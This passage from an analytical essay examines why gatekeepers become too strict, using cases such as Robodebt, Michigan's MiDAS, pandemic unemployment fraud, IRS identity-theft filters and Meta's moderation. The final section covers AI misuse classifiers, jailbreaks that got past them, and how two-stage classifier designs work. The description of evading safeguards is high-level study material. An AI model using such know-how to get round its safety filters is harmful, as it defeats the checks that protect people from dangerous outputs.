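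Refunds did not make up for evictions, bankruptcies and lost credit. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

The federal lawsuit by Cole and others was less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors did not have to face trial (Sutton, 2023). By then only four claimants remained, and the state had not immediately taken benefits away from any of them. The court held that the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, so its decision did not endorse MiDAS's accuracy.

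### Did cheats force either government to tighten?

Both governments became much stricter and wrongly accused many honest people, but neither case had the adaptive attackers that the hypothesis requires. Robodebt began with income that people had reported between 2010 and 2013, and MiDAS assessed cases going back as far as 2007, so nobody could have shaped those reports to evade a system that did not yet exist.

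Cheats might still have been evading the older checks. In Australia, for example, they could have kept their mismatches small enough that staff would not choose their files. The Royal Commission's overview does not mention any such tactic as a reason for the scheme.

The new systems would also have worked poorly against skilled cheats. Both relied on wages that employers had reported, so somebody who worked for cash would leave nothing to average. But an honest casual worker could avoid a false match only by finding steadier work. Averaging could catch people who had carelessly or naively failed to report wages from an ordinary job, but Australia's earlier reviews could do that too, with much better evidence.

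Michigan did have criminals who disguised themselves, mainly by stealing identities, but a separate fraud investigation unit pursued them. The unit's former head testified that this work had "absolutely nothing" to do with the administrative findings in the lawsuit. Organised fraudsters attacked Michigan's unemployment system during the pandemic, years after MiDAS had stopped issuing findings by itself.

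Money is a better explanation for the tightening. Robodebt's savings depended on finding many debts with very little staff time. Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of Michigan's MiDAS, alongside efficiency and reducing fraud. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first review, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and lawmakers took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The agency could collect money from false findings, though this doesn't prove that officials wanted them.

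If wrongful accusations bring in penalties and the accused seldom appeal, a gatekeeper may count a false positive as a gain. In the signal detection model, a gatekeeper that cared only about revenue would then do best to flag everybody, however easy the cheats were to recognise. Neither agency went that far. Both eventually paid heavily for their mistakes, but only years later, when different officials were often in charge.

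The reversed burden of proof made the effect of bad evidence much worse. If the departments had treated an average only as a reason to ask employers for exact figures, the honest recipient in the worked example would have suffered at most a delay. Because failing to reply counted against recipients, people could lose their case just because they had moved house.

### The best case for blaming fraud

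Before Michigan introduced MiDAS, a director of its unemployment agency who read the state's audit could reasonably have concluded that the agency was too lenient. *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (Pluta, 2011) reported that state auditors blamed the agency for an estimated $260 million in losses from mistakes and undetected fraud. Michigan had also borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to keep paying unemployment benefits. Carr adds that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

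The agency judged that some of the people MiDAS flagged were cheating, and the final review left 18,856 fraud findings in place. If the agency had done nothing, those people would have kept the money.

This evidence supports the claim that losses from fraud and error helped persuade Michigan to become stricter, but it does not show that cheats had become harder to recognise. The auditors said the agency was struggling with a surge in claims during the recession and had accidentally overpaid people in thousands of cases. The agency also disputed some of their findings of fraud. Even if all $260 million had been fraud, it would have equalled only about 7% of the federal loans. The state needed those loans mainly because unemployment had risen above 14%.

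The argument is harder to make for Australia, where the Royal Commission heard that there was very little fraud. Recipients sometimes reported their income wrongly, partly because irregular earnings rarely lined up with the fortnights the department used to calculate benefits. The government could legitimately try to recover any resulting overpayments. But it would have needed to know what people had earned in each fortnight, which the old reviews had obtained from employers when necessary.

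Exaggerated beliefs about fraud may still have mattered in both places, since overestimating how common fraud is is enough to make a gatekeeper stricter. In Australia, these beliefs also made it easier to dismiss complaints. When the wrong debts became public in early 2017, ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. The scheme continued to average incomes for almost three more years.

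## Do real waves of fraud lead to more wrongful rejections?

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS was a response to a new wave of skilled cheats, but other American gatekeepers have faced one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits, and identity thieves have been claiming other people's tax refunds for much longer. When officials tightened their checks in response, they sometimes caught far more honest people. California froze the benefits of about 600,000 honest claimants, and one change to the federal tax filters increased the number of honest returns they flagged in one category almost eightfold. But across all the identity-theft filters, the share of flags that were wrong has not risen with fraud.

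### Michigan loosened before it tightened

In spring 2020 Congress created temporary unemployment benefits without the basic safeguards of the states' regular programmes. By September 2022, federal auditors had counted $45.6 billion paid in four areas with a high risk of fraud, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), cited the inspector general's later estimate that fraudsters had probably received more than $76 billion nationally.

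An identity thief applies with a real person's name and Social Security number, so the application can look much like an honest one. Michigan also made this fraud easier. At the peak, people filed 77 times as many claims as in a normal week, and politicians of both parties pressed the agency to pay quickly. On 28 March 2020, the agency moved all its fraud investigators to other work. From 5 April to 19 May, a programming error allowed first payments to go out before the agency's fraud software had screened the claims. Consultants later estimated that imposters had probably received $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion on claims filed between March and October.

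The agency told auditors that more than 99.54% of this fraud happened in the first 90 days. That figure looks like a mistake. The agency also reported that 0.46% of the benefits it paid over the following year probably went to imposters, and the two percentages add up to exactly 100 even though they measure different things.

Michigan cracked down quickly. Bridge Michigan reported in summer 2020 that the state's computer system, which was still MiDAS, had flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, almost a third. Tonya Bosman, a Detroit server who had lost her job, said she tried more than 30 times to upload documents proving her identity. Steve Gray, the agency's director, said it had stopped payments on active accounts because of what it learned from police about how imposters were presenting themselves. A spokesman refused to explain the flags in detail, saying criminals often used such information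 to devise new strategies.

By 6 July the agency had resolved 445,000 of the flagged claims and left 95,000 frozen, but it did not disclose how many were fraudulent. State police had warned that more than 100,000 claims might be false. If exactly 100,000 were false and the system had flagged every one, 81% of its flags would have been wrong. Most of the honest claimants it flagged were probably delayed rather than permanently refused, since the agency said it had paid 97% of eligible claimants.

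A large backlog remained long after the wave. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* reports that state auditors found about 800,000 fraud investigations open on 8 December 2022. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, or roughly 640,000 cases. These cannot all be counted as wrongful rejections, because many may have come from imposters who gave up once the agency asked questions. The files would not distinguish those imposters from honest people who gave up.

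The agency counted only $6,537 in payments to imposters in 2022, out of about $628 million in benefits, but it kept looking harder for other kinds of fraud. It had opened 30,938 investigations into problems such as unreported wages before the end of 2023, compared with 7,782 in 2019. The agency attributed much of the increase to cross-checks against other government databases. It did not report how many of the people it investigated were honest, so the increase could reflect better detection, excessive suspicion or both.

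### California freezes 1.1 million claims

California was slower to react. The federal government warned the state's Employment Development Department about the risk of fraud in spring 2020, but the department waited four months to act. The state auditor blamed such delays for at least $10.4 billion in payments on fraudulent claims, according to the Associated Press's *Audit: California jobless agency's inaction led to fraud*. The department began using a new identity check in October 2020 and added more fraud detection tools in January 2021, Courthouse News reported.

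In December 2020 it also hired a consultant to search nearly 10 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the state legislature's advisers, the consultant flagged 1.1 million claims, and the department stopped paying them without warning. Claimants had to prove their identity through a new online service or lose their accounts. About 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without benefits.

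At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong. The false positive rate was at least 6%, because there cannot have been more than 10 million honest claims. Both figures could be higher, since some honest people may never have completed the check.

This sequence supports the hypothesis better than the Dutch, Australian or earlier Michigan cases do. Criminals stole billions of dollars, the department searched for them, and it stopped paying hundreds of thousands of honest people. The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that the department could have given claimants 30 days to prove their identity before it cut them off. That would have spared many honest workers, though it would also have given thieves another month of payments.

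California rejected even more people for missing paperwork. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, mostly because workers had not sent identity documents in time or the department had not processed them. At the time, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. About 200,000 of the rejected workers appealed, and judges overturned 78% of those decisions. We can't simply apply that percentage to all 3.4 million claims, because honest workers had much more reason to appeal than imposters did.

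The department told legislators that it had denied only 705,000 claims. It later explained that it had left out people who were eligible for benefits but had broken procedural rules.

The department's estimate of fraud was also unreliable. It suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in the temporary federal programmes and $1.3 billion in the regular state programme. In the state programme, it counted a claim as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. But many workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply. The department counted honest workers who ignored the request as fraudulent and left them out of its count of mistakes. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure for fraud in the state programme might be as low as $100 million.

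### Tax refunds

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, has published figures on its mistakes for longer. The IRS runs each tax return through identity-theft filters before it pays a refund. If a filter flags a return, the IRS holds the refund and looks for other evidence that the return is genuine. If it finds none, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove their identity online, by telephone, in person or by post.

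The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, publishes what she calls a false positive rate, which the IRS calls the "false detection rate". The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Fraud Detection* defines it in a way that actually makes it the share of flags that are wrong. Every percentage in the table below uses this measure.

The 2018 figures come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), and the 2021 figure comes from its *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024). The two most recent figures come from *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The figures for the remaining years are the Advocate's numbers as reported by NBC Washington, Intuit's *IRS Falling Down on the Job of Helping ID Theft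 Victims* and Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate finds problems with tax refund delays and taxpayer service*.

| Year | Wrong flags, identity-theft filters | Wrong flags, other refund fraud filters |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (filing season) | 34% | – |
| 2018 (to early October) | 63% | 81% |
| 2019 | 63% | 71%, not counting one new filter |
| 2021 | over 61% | – |
| 2023 | 55% | – |
| 2024 | 52% | – |

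TIGTA gives an average of 59% for 2018 to 2022, with a low of 47% that must have occurred in 2020 or 2022.

These figures do not rise and fall with fraud. The Advocate's office described a significant increase in fraudulent returns during the pandemic, but the share of wrong flags in 2021 was about the same as in 2018 and 2019. The share also did not jump when fraud declined. The filters stopped 652,119 fraudulent returns in 2017, according to Tax Notes' *TIGTA Reviews IRS Efforts to Combat Tax-Related Identity Theft*. By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed only about 185,000 for that year, although it was still reviewing others.

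However, the share of flags that are wrong is a poor measure of harm, because a rise in fraud lowers it even if the filters stay the same. The number of honest people flagged is more useful. The filters flagged about 1.3 million honest returns in 2015, though that figure covers only the filing season. In 2021 they flagged 4.1 million returns, of which about 2.5 million were honest. In 2024 they flagged 2.4 million honest returns, or 1.4% of all returns filed. Honest taxpayers may well have been worse off in 2021 than in 2015, but there is little sign that the number of honest returns flagged kept rising after that.

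The IRS has also reduced its identity-theft filters from about 200 in 2018 to 76 in 2025. Every week it now releases returns that a second analysis finds unlikely to be fraudulent, and it released almost 634,000 this way between 2023 and 2025.

### One change to the filters

Fraud clearly led to more wrongful flags in one case that is not visible in the averages. The IRS noticed more identity theft among returns with a particular feature, which TIGTA blacked out in its published audit. Some filters skipped returns with this feature until the IRS closed the gap in 2024. Thieves may have found the gap, although the audit does not establish that they knew about it.

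| Returns with this feature | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78,000 | 263,000 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 22% | 50% |
| Honest returns flagged | about 17,000 | about 132,000 |
| Other returns flagged | about 61,000 | about 132,000 |

The filters caught roughly twice as many suspicious returns as before, but flagged almost eight times as many honest ones. About 62% of the 185,000 additional flags were wrong. Signal detection theory predicts this result when a gatekeeper starts to flag cases it previously passed as low-risk, though TIGTA called it an "unintended consequence".

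The timing of the data makes the increase more convincing. TIGTA measured both percentages in early 2025, so honest people flagged in 2023 had an extra year to come forward. That should have raised the 2023 figure.

In the same year, the share of flags that were wrong fell from 55% to 52% across all the identity-theft filters. So the IRS can tighten one rule after an attack and still become more accurate overall, and an annual average would not show the people the new rule hurt.

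### The people who never answer

The official share of wrong flags is probably too low. Of the 4.4 million returns flagged in 2024, the IRS counted 2.4 million as legitimate and about 185,000 as confirmed identity theft. It had put the remaining returns, around 1.8 million, in neither group. When a taxpayer does not answer the letter, the IRS presumes a thief filed the return and keeps the refund.

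In late 2020 the IRS went from sending taxpayers two letters to sending one, because of paper shortages and the rise in fraudulent returns. It was still sending only one in 2024. This is evidence that a wave of fraud hurt honest people without any change to a threshold, because the IRS had more suspicious returns to handle and gave each taxpayer fewer chances to respond.

The Advocate's office tested whether people who hadn't responded were really fraudsters. It looked for people whose 2020 refund was still frozen, but whose return for the following year had raised no suspicion and whose wages and tax payments appeared consistent. It found more than 88,000, with a median income below $7,500 and a median refund of about $1,800. In December 2023 it wrote to nearly 4,000 of them offering help, then sent a reminder. Just over 7% then proved their identity, compared with 3.1% of similar people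 who received no letter.

The 93% who didn't respond weren't necessarily thieves. The office's telephone message warned callers that they might wait four weeks for a reply, and its staff closed some cases too early. In an earlier study, many taxpayers had also said they never received the original IRS letter. Separately, the IRS eventually accepted 49,510 returns from the same tax year that it had archived as unanswered. Those taxpayers took an average of 18 months to prove who they were.

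Missed fraud also hurts honest people. If the IRS pays a thief, the real taxpayer has to prove that somebody else filed the return, which takes about 18 months. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds* reports that 316,000 such cases were unresolved at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The IRS took an average of 13 days to process a flagged return once the taxpayer had proved their identity. On those figures alone, a miss delays an honest person about 40 times as long as a false positive. This is a serious argument for strict filters, but the 13-day average excludes the wait for the letter asking for proof of identity, and it leaves out everyone who never answered that letter.

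The IRS has used the comparison to defend its approach. It set itself a goal of 49% wrong flags in 2017, which the Taxpayer Advocate Service criticised as unambitious in *MSP #9*. The IRS later refused to set a maximum, telling the Advocate that it already weighed lost revenue against the burden on taxpayers (*MSP #5*).

### A similar error rate without a wave

HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments after checking claimants against travel records. In the first full rollout, 59% of the suspensions turned out to be wrong, even though HMRC was not reacting to organised criminals with stolen identities.

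That is the same as the IRS's average for 2018 to 2022 and close to California's 55%. So this share of a gatekeeper's flags can be wrong with or without a wave of attackers.

### What else changed at the same time

The dates can show that officials tightened checks after fraud rose, and the officials' explanations can show that fraud was the reason. It is much harder to work out how many honest people would have had trouble even without the tighter checks.

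The pandemic cases are hard to interpret mainly because the number of claims rose along with fraud. In normal times, California pays 15% to 20% of new claimants late. That share rose to about 25% during the Great Recession, when fraud with stolen identities was still rare, and to between 30% and 50% during the pandemic. At least some of the pandemic delays would therefore have happened without the fraud, because so many people lost their jobs at once.

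Staffing had a similar effect at the IRS. In 2020 its filters flagged 5.2 million refund claims of all kinds, and about 18% of the refunds held for identity checks took more than 120 days. But the IRS had closed its mail facilities and call centres that spring, so it was slow to send letters and read the replies. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Introductory Remarks by the National Taxpayer Advocate* (2021) adds that the IRS workforce had shrunk by about 20% since 2010. According to Bramwell's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, the agency more recently lost another 27% of its staff. Any increase in delays after those cuts would be weak evidence of a new wave of fraud.

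New rules can also cause a surge in mistakes by themselves. In the first nine months of 2018, the Advocate's office received 63,637 complaints about refunds held for wage checks, up from 16,432 a year earlier. A new filter caused many of them. It searched for employers' wage records only once a week, and staff had to load some records by hand, so honest returns looked suspicious until the filter found the matching records. The IRS arranged for daily searches in 2019. That year, the share of flags that were wrong fell to 71% for this group of filters, but that figure excludes another new filter that stopped nearly 1.1 million returns, more than half of which led to refunds.

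Comparing places that faced the same attackers avoids some of these problems. The pandemic fraud hit the whole country, but from 2019 to 2021 California's judges overturned more than half of the department's decisions when workers appealed, while judges in other states overturned less than a quarter. California's judges had been overturning about half for years before the pandemic. The Legislative Analyst's Office blamed the way the state ran its programme, including pressure from the employers who pay for it and from federal officials who want fewer mistaken payments. The fraud can explain why California froze 1.1 million claims at once, but not the wrongful refusals that were already common before the pandemic.

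## Why do some gatekeepers stay too strict while others loosen?

For years before the pandemic, judges in California overturned about half of the unemployment decisions that workers appealed, and the state kept making similar ones. HMRC, by contrast, brought back a payroll check within weeks of the first signs that the agency was cutting off honest parents. Some gatekeepers may stay strict because they have little reason to loosen. Somebody gets blamed when a cheat gets through, but wrongful rejections are scattered and often leave no record. Flagging people can also save or raise money. Most rejected people cannot go elsewhere and do not appeal, and those who give up look like cheats, so the rejections appear correct in the gatekeeper's own data.

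### Mistakes that nobody sees

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in admissions, healthcare and criminal justice, where decision-makers learn outcomes only for the people they accept. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. It accepts 900, of whom 20 default, and rejects 100, of whom 70 would have repaid. Of these mistakes, the bank sees only the 20 defaults, which give it reason to tighten its standards, even though it wrongly rejected more than three times as many people.

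A detector that learns from its own decisions can get stuck being too strict. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains that if the detector wrongly rates a case as bad and blocks it, nobody sees what would have happened, so the rating may never improve. Giving extra weight to the kinds of case that rarely get through can correct the bias, but it can't help with kinds that are always blocked.

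Politicians do sometimes take the blame for hurting honest people, especially when they hurt many at once. The Dutch minister Frans Weekers lost his job in 2014 over late childcare payments. The benefits department also wrongly accused parents of fraud, but those parents were spread over many childcare agencies and several years, and their cases took much longer to cause a scandal.

Misses can also be hard to see. The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its ruling *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns a man who posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta banned him only after she complained to employees she knew. The board pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

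An organization may count its wrongful rejections and still not act on them. The IRS knew what share of its flags were wrong but refused to set a maximum for that share.

### People who give up

Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 are cheats and 600 are honest, and asks them all for documents. If 400 of the honest people reply, the agency clears them, counts everyone else as a cheat, and concludes that 60% of its flags were right. If it makes the form so difficult that only 200 reply, it concludes that 80% were right. The true figure is 40% in both cases. An agency that judges itself this way will look more accurate the harder it makes it for honest people to clear themselves. California's unemployment department made this mistake when it counted people who ignored its identity check as fraudulent.

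*Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk, 2008) argued that economists should treat eligible people who never apply as another kind of wrongful refusal. It distinguished eligible people who don't apply, eligible people who apply and are turned down, and ineligible people who get paid. Surveys often can't separate the first two groups, because they show only that an eligible person receives nothing. Few studies had tried to measure wrongful decisions directly. One study of American disability insurance estimated that about 20% of awards and 60% of rejections were wrong.

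In their model, the government can test applicants more rigorously, for example with extra interviews or documents. Stricter tests identify who is poor more accurately, but they also make applying take more time and money. People apply only if their chance of success justifies the effort. For someone who is indifferent to risk, that chance must be at least the cost of applying divided by the benefit. If the benefit is $1,000 and applying costs the equivalent of $100, a 10% chance is enough, but if a stricter test raises the cost to $400, they need a 40% chance. Some eligible people will still apply, because the stricter test also makes them more likely to succeed, but others will stay away, particularly if they are unsure whether they qualify.

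Kleven and Kopczuk assumed that the government wants to guarantee a minimum income to as many poor people as possible on a limited budget. They proved that the best programme is either open to everyone or highly complex. The government accepts that complexity will make some eligible people miss out, because the hassle also keeps many ineligible people from applying. On this account, a gatekeeper may stay strict for years even when the people running it know about the harm.

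The argument depends on whether the hassle improves accuracy. Fannin (2025), in *Can reducing administrative burdens increase benefit amounts?*, studied American states that let people on SNAP, the federal food aid programme, report less information between reviews. Payment error rates fell and benefits rose. Part of the fall may come from how errors are defined, since a change people no longer have to report may not count as one. Even so, the result suggests that some paperwork harms honest people without stopping many wrong payments.

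In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, Herd and Moynihan (2025) count as burdens paperwork, the effort of finding out what a programme offers and requires, and the emotional strain of dealing with officials. In a survey of low-wage workers who had dealt with SNAP or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, between 9% and 32% reported burdens, depending on the type, and learning about eligibility was the most common problem (*The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid*, 2025). People who give up at that stage do not appear in the agency's records.

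### Money, appeals and tired staff

Financial incentives mattered in some of the benefit scandals, including the Dutch one, where the department had a recovery target. But any benefits agency saves money when it stops a payment, and HMRC still reversed course quickly, so savings alone don't explain why some agencies stay strict. The incentive seems strongest where a budget already depends on the savings, as it did with Robodebt.

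Appeals tend to correct individual decisions without changing the rule. Only about 6% of the workers California disqualified during the pandemic appealed, although most of those appeals succeeded. Robodebt continued despite repeated tribunal rulings against it, and ended only once income averaging itself was challenged in a federal court. Courts can also entrench a strict rule, as the Dutch Council of State did.

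Overloaded staff can make a gatekeeper looser or stricter. Complaints from employees helped end Michigan's automatic fraud findings, whereas a shortage of experienced staff led HMRC to drop its payroll check, which made its screening stricter.

### Meta raises its thresholds

A private platform that removes too much may lose users, and the advertising they attract, to competitors. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would stop looking for every kind of violation and focus on illegal and severe ones. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg presented this as a way to protect free expression, but admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

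Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of posts a day, 10% to 20% of removals may have been mistakes, excluding those made against large spam attacks. Meta then switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and sometimes required several layers of review. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

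The share of removals that were wrong fell less sharply. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) lists it as just under 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram worldwide in that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists it as about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram by mid-2026. These figures may not cover quite the same removals as the 2024 estimate.

Much of the improvement came from removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If a company halves its removals and the share of mistakes falls from 15% to 10%, the number of mistakes falls by two-thirds. Social Media Today also objected that anyone who removes far less will make fewer mistakes.

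By Meta's own count, loosening enforcement led to only a small increase in missed violations. Between late 2024 and early 2025, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people saw on Facebook, and violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increases mainly to a surge in such posts, and partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes. Violent content had reached 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, but Meta had since changed how its reviewers label samples, and it attributed the latest rise to real-world events. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that Meta had also changed its rules in January 2025. A post that the new rules allow counts as neither a miss nor a correct removal, however harmful it is.

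Meta's loosening mostly concerned what ordinary users say, where a missed violation usually does less harm. It did not relax in the same way towards its most organised opponents. It acted against 1 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025, up from 631 million a year earlier, although this may only mean that more people were creating them.

### The banned accounts

A few months after the announcement, tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, which told some of their stories in *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A former teacher from London, whom it called Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May 2025. He spent a month appealing, and a human moderator confirmed the ban. Meta apologised and restored the account at the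 end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. In July it widened its rules so that it could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). That change came too late to explain bans from April or May. Nobody outside Meta knows how many bans were wrong, because its published error rates are for removed content rather than bans, and some of the people who complained may have broken the rules.

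Meta has good reason to use a lower threshold for child abuse than for insults, since a miss does far more harm. Child abuse cases also need a better appeals process, because a false accusation does more harm than the removal of a post. But many of the 750 or more people who sent the Oversight Board comments said they could not appeal or could not reach a human being. The board has no authority to hear users' complaints about banned accounts.

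How quickly Meta corrected a mistake often depended on who complained. One woman had been locked out of her Instagram account for more than two weeks when Meta restored it, about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. In October 2026 Meta wrongly suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes. That month a Brazilian court threatened Meta with fines of about $98,000 a day if it did not treat both presidential candidates equally. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta responded in part by promising human review within two hours whenever its systems restricted the campaigns' advertising accounts.

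*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, by contrast, Meta took a week to reject an appeal from Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, and told her that she could not request another review. Meta replied that older tools had banned the accounts in the news reports, and that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff while catching 10% more violations. If that is right, better detection is reducing both kinds of error, although most of the mistakes would remain after a 13% reduction.

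### When the Dutch government overcorrected

After believing too few parents, the Dutch government began to believe nearly all of them. In 2020 it decided to compensate victims of the childcare benefits scandal, expecting several thousand, and it eventually paid 44,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents had not been victims, citing seven sources and internal emails and memos. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) adds that each had received €30,000 or more. If NRC is right, the government paid at least €600 million by mistake.

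The government counted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their allowance without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. The dispute is about the records of these letters. Officials thought the records were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received a letter. Government auditors later found a consistent set of records. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials had refused to use it because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

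Palmen (2026), the junior minister responsible for the compensation, told parliament that NRC's account was incorrect or incomplete. The records could show that the authority had sent a standard letter, but not everything that had happened to a parent, and many parents might qualify as victims for other reasons. Checking this would mean reassessing every case, which Palmen considered impractical and likely to cause great unrest. Palmen also confirmed that staff had warned before 2024 that the policy was generous and that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing. Each time, the department had kept the policy or made only small changes.

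A second junior finance minister, Eerenberg (2026), called the decision to believe parents a political choice with broad support in parliament, and said the state would never ask for the money back. By the end of June 2026, the state had used the records in eight civil cases and in all of them found letters that the parents had supposedly never received. Eerenberg warned that parents who go to court are not typical. In one of the eight cases, the family had received about €718,000 in total, and the court found that the authority had not acted unlawfully.

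The true number of mistaken payments therefore remains unknown, and the government has chosen not to find out. Officials had treated a missing reply as evidence against the parent during the scandal, but in the compensation scheme they treated a missing letter as evidence against the state. This fits the idea that gatekeepers avoid whichever mistake they expect to be blamed for, which after 2019 was rejecting another honest parent. A better reason for the policy was that careful checks would have made real victims wait even longer.

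### How long did each gatekeeper take to reverse?

| Gatekeeper | Early warning | Reversal | Time taken | Could people leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC's travel check | First signs of trouble, 2025 | New enquiries stopped, payroll check restored | 2–4 weeks | No |
| MiDAS | Judge blames a glitch, April 2014 | Automatic findings stopped, August 2015 | 16 months | No |
| Robodebt | Press reports, December 2016 | Reliance on averages ended, November 2019 | 35 months | No |
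| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | MP's motion, November 2010 | Proportionate payments, December 2019 | 9 years | No |
| Meta's account bans | Users' complaints, spring 2025 | None by July 2026 | Over a year so far | Yes |

The times depend heavily on what counts as a warning. Robodebt's reversal took about five years from the first internal legal advice, and the Dutch reversal took 28 months from the Ombudsman's report of August 2017. Meta's change to its post filters is missing because there is no obvious date to count from.

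Users' ability to leave does not explain why some gatekeepers loosened and others stayed strict. HMRC reversed fastest, although British parents can't claim Child Benefit from anyone else. Meta loosened its filters for ordinary posts while complaints about its bans continued, although the same users were free to leave in both cases. Leaving a social network can also be a heavy loss. Duncan Edmonstone, a man with advanced lung cancer whom Meta banned for 12 days, told the BBC that his Facebook support groups were his lifeline. A company that bans someone by mistake has already lost that customer, so it faces commercial pressure only if others leave in protest.

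Customers may have more influence when they can easily switch providers and complain together. Anthropic loosened the filters on Claude Fable 5, whose users could switch to other companies' models.

The cost of the remedy seems to explain more of the difference between the public agencies. HMRC could restore a simpler version of a check it already knew how to run. If the Australian government had gone back to asking employers for exact figures, it would have lost most of the savings that justified Robodebt. The Dutch department could also cite rulings in its favour from the country's highest administrative court. But these are only a handful of cases, and all of them became public, so the table would not include a gatekeeper that has wrongly rejected people for decades without attracting attention.

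## What happened when an AI company tightened its misuse filters?

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with filters it had deliberately made too strict. Three weeks later, after researchers had found a way past the filters, Anthropic made them stricter still. By November it had loosened them three times. Official inquiries had to reconstruct why governments tightened their benefit checks. Anthropic gave its reasons at each step, so it is easier to judge whether attackers caused its changes, though most of the figures are the company's own.

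### How misuse filters work

A misuse filter, which developers call a safety classifier, is a smaller AI system that reads a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but they add the filter as a second check because users sometimes defeat that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

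Anthropic writes rules for what a filter should allow and block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The filter then learns from artificial conversations based on the rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused about one in 260 ordinary requests (0.38%) and made the model 24% more expensive to run.

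Testers later found new ways past this system. It checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was dangerous only as a reply to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a replacement that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

Reading everything this way made the filter use 50% more computation, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first adds little computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes as it writes. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system passes it to a more capable filter and combines the two scores, whereas Robodebt treated its crude first signal as proof of a debt. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which means 500 in every million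 would have been refused.

The two stages tend to make different mistakes, so they are more accurate together than either is alone. The first stage also averages its score over a run of text, because otherwise one odd word in a harmless answer could look like an attack.

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage only checks whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. In both designs, the first stage can make many mistakes without much harm to honest users, as long as the second is accurate.

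### Both kinds of error can fall together

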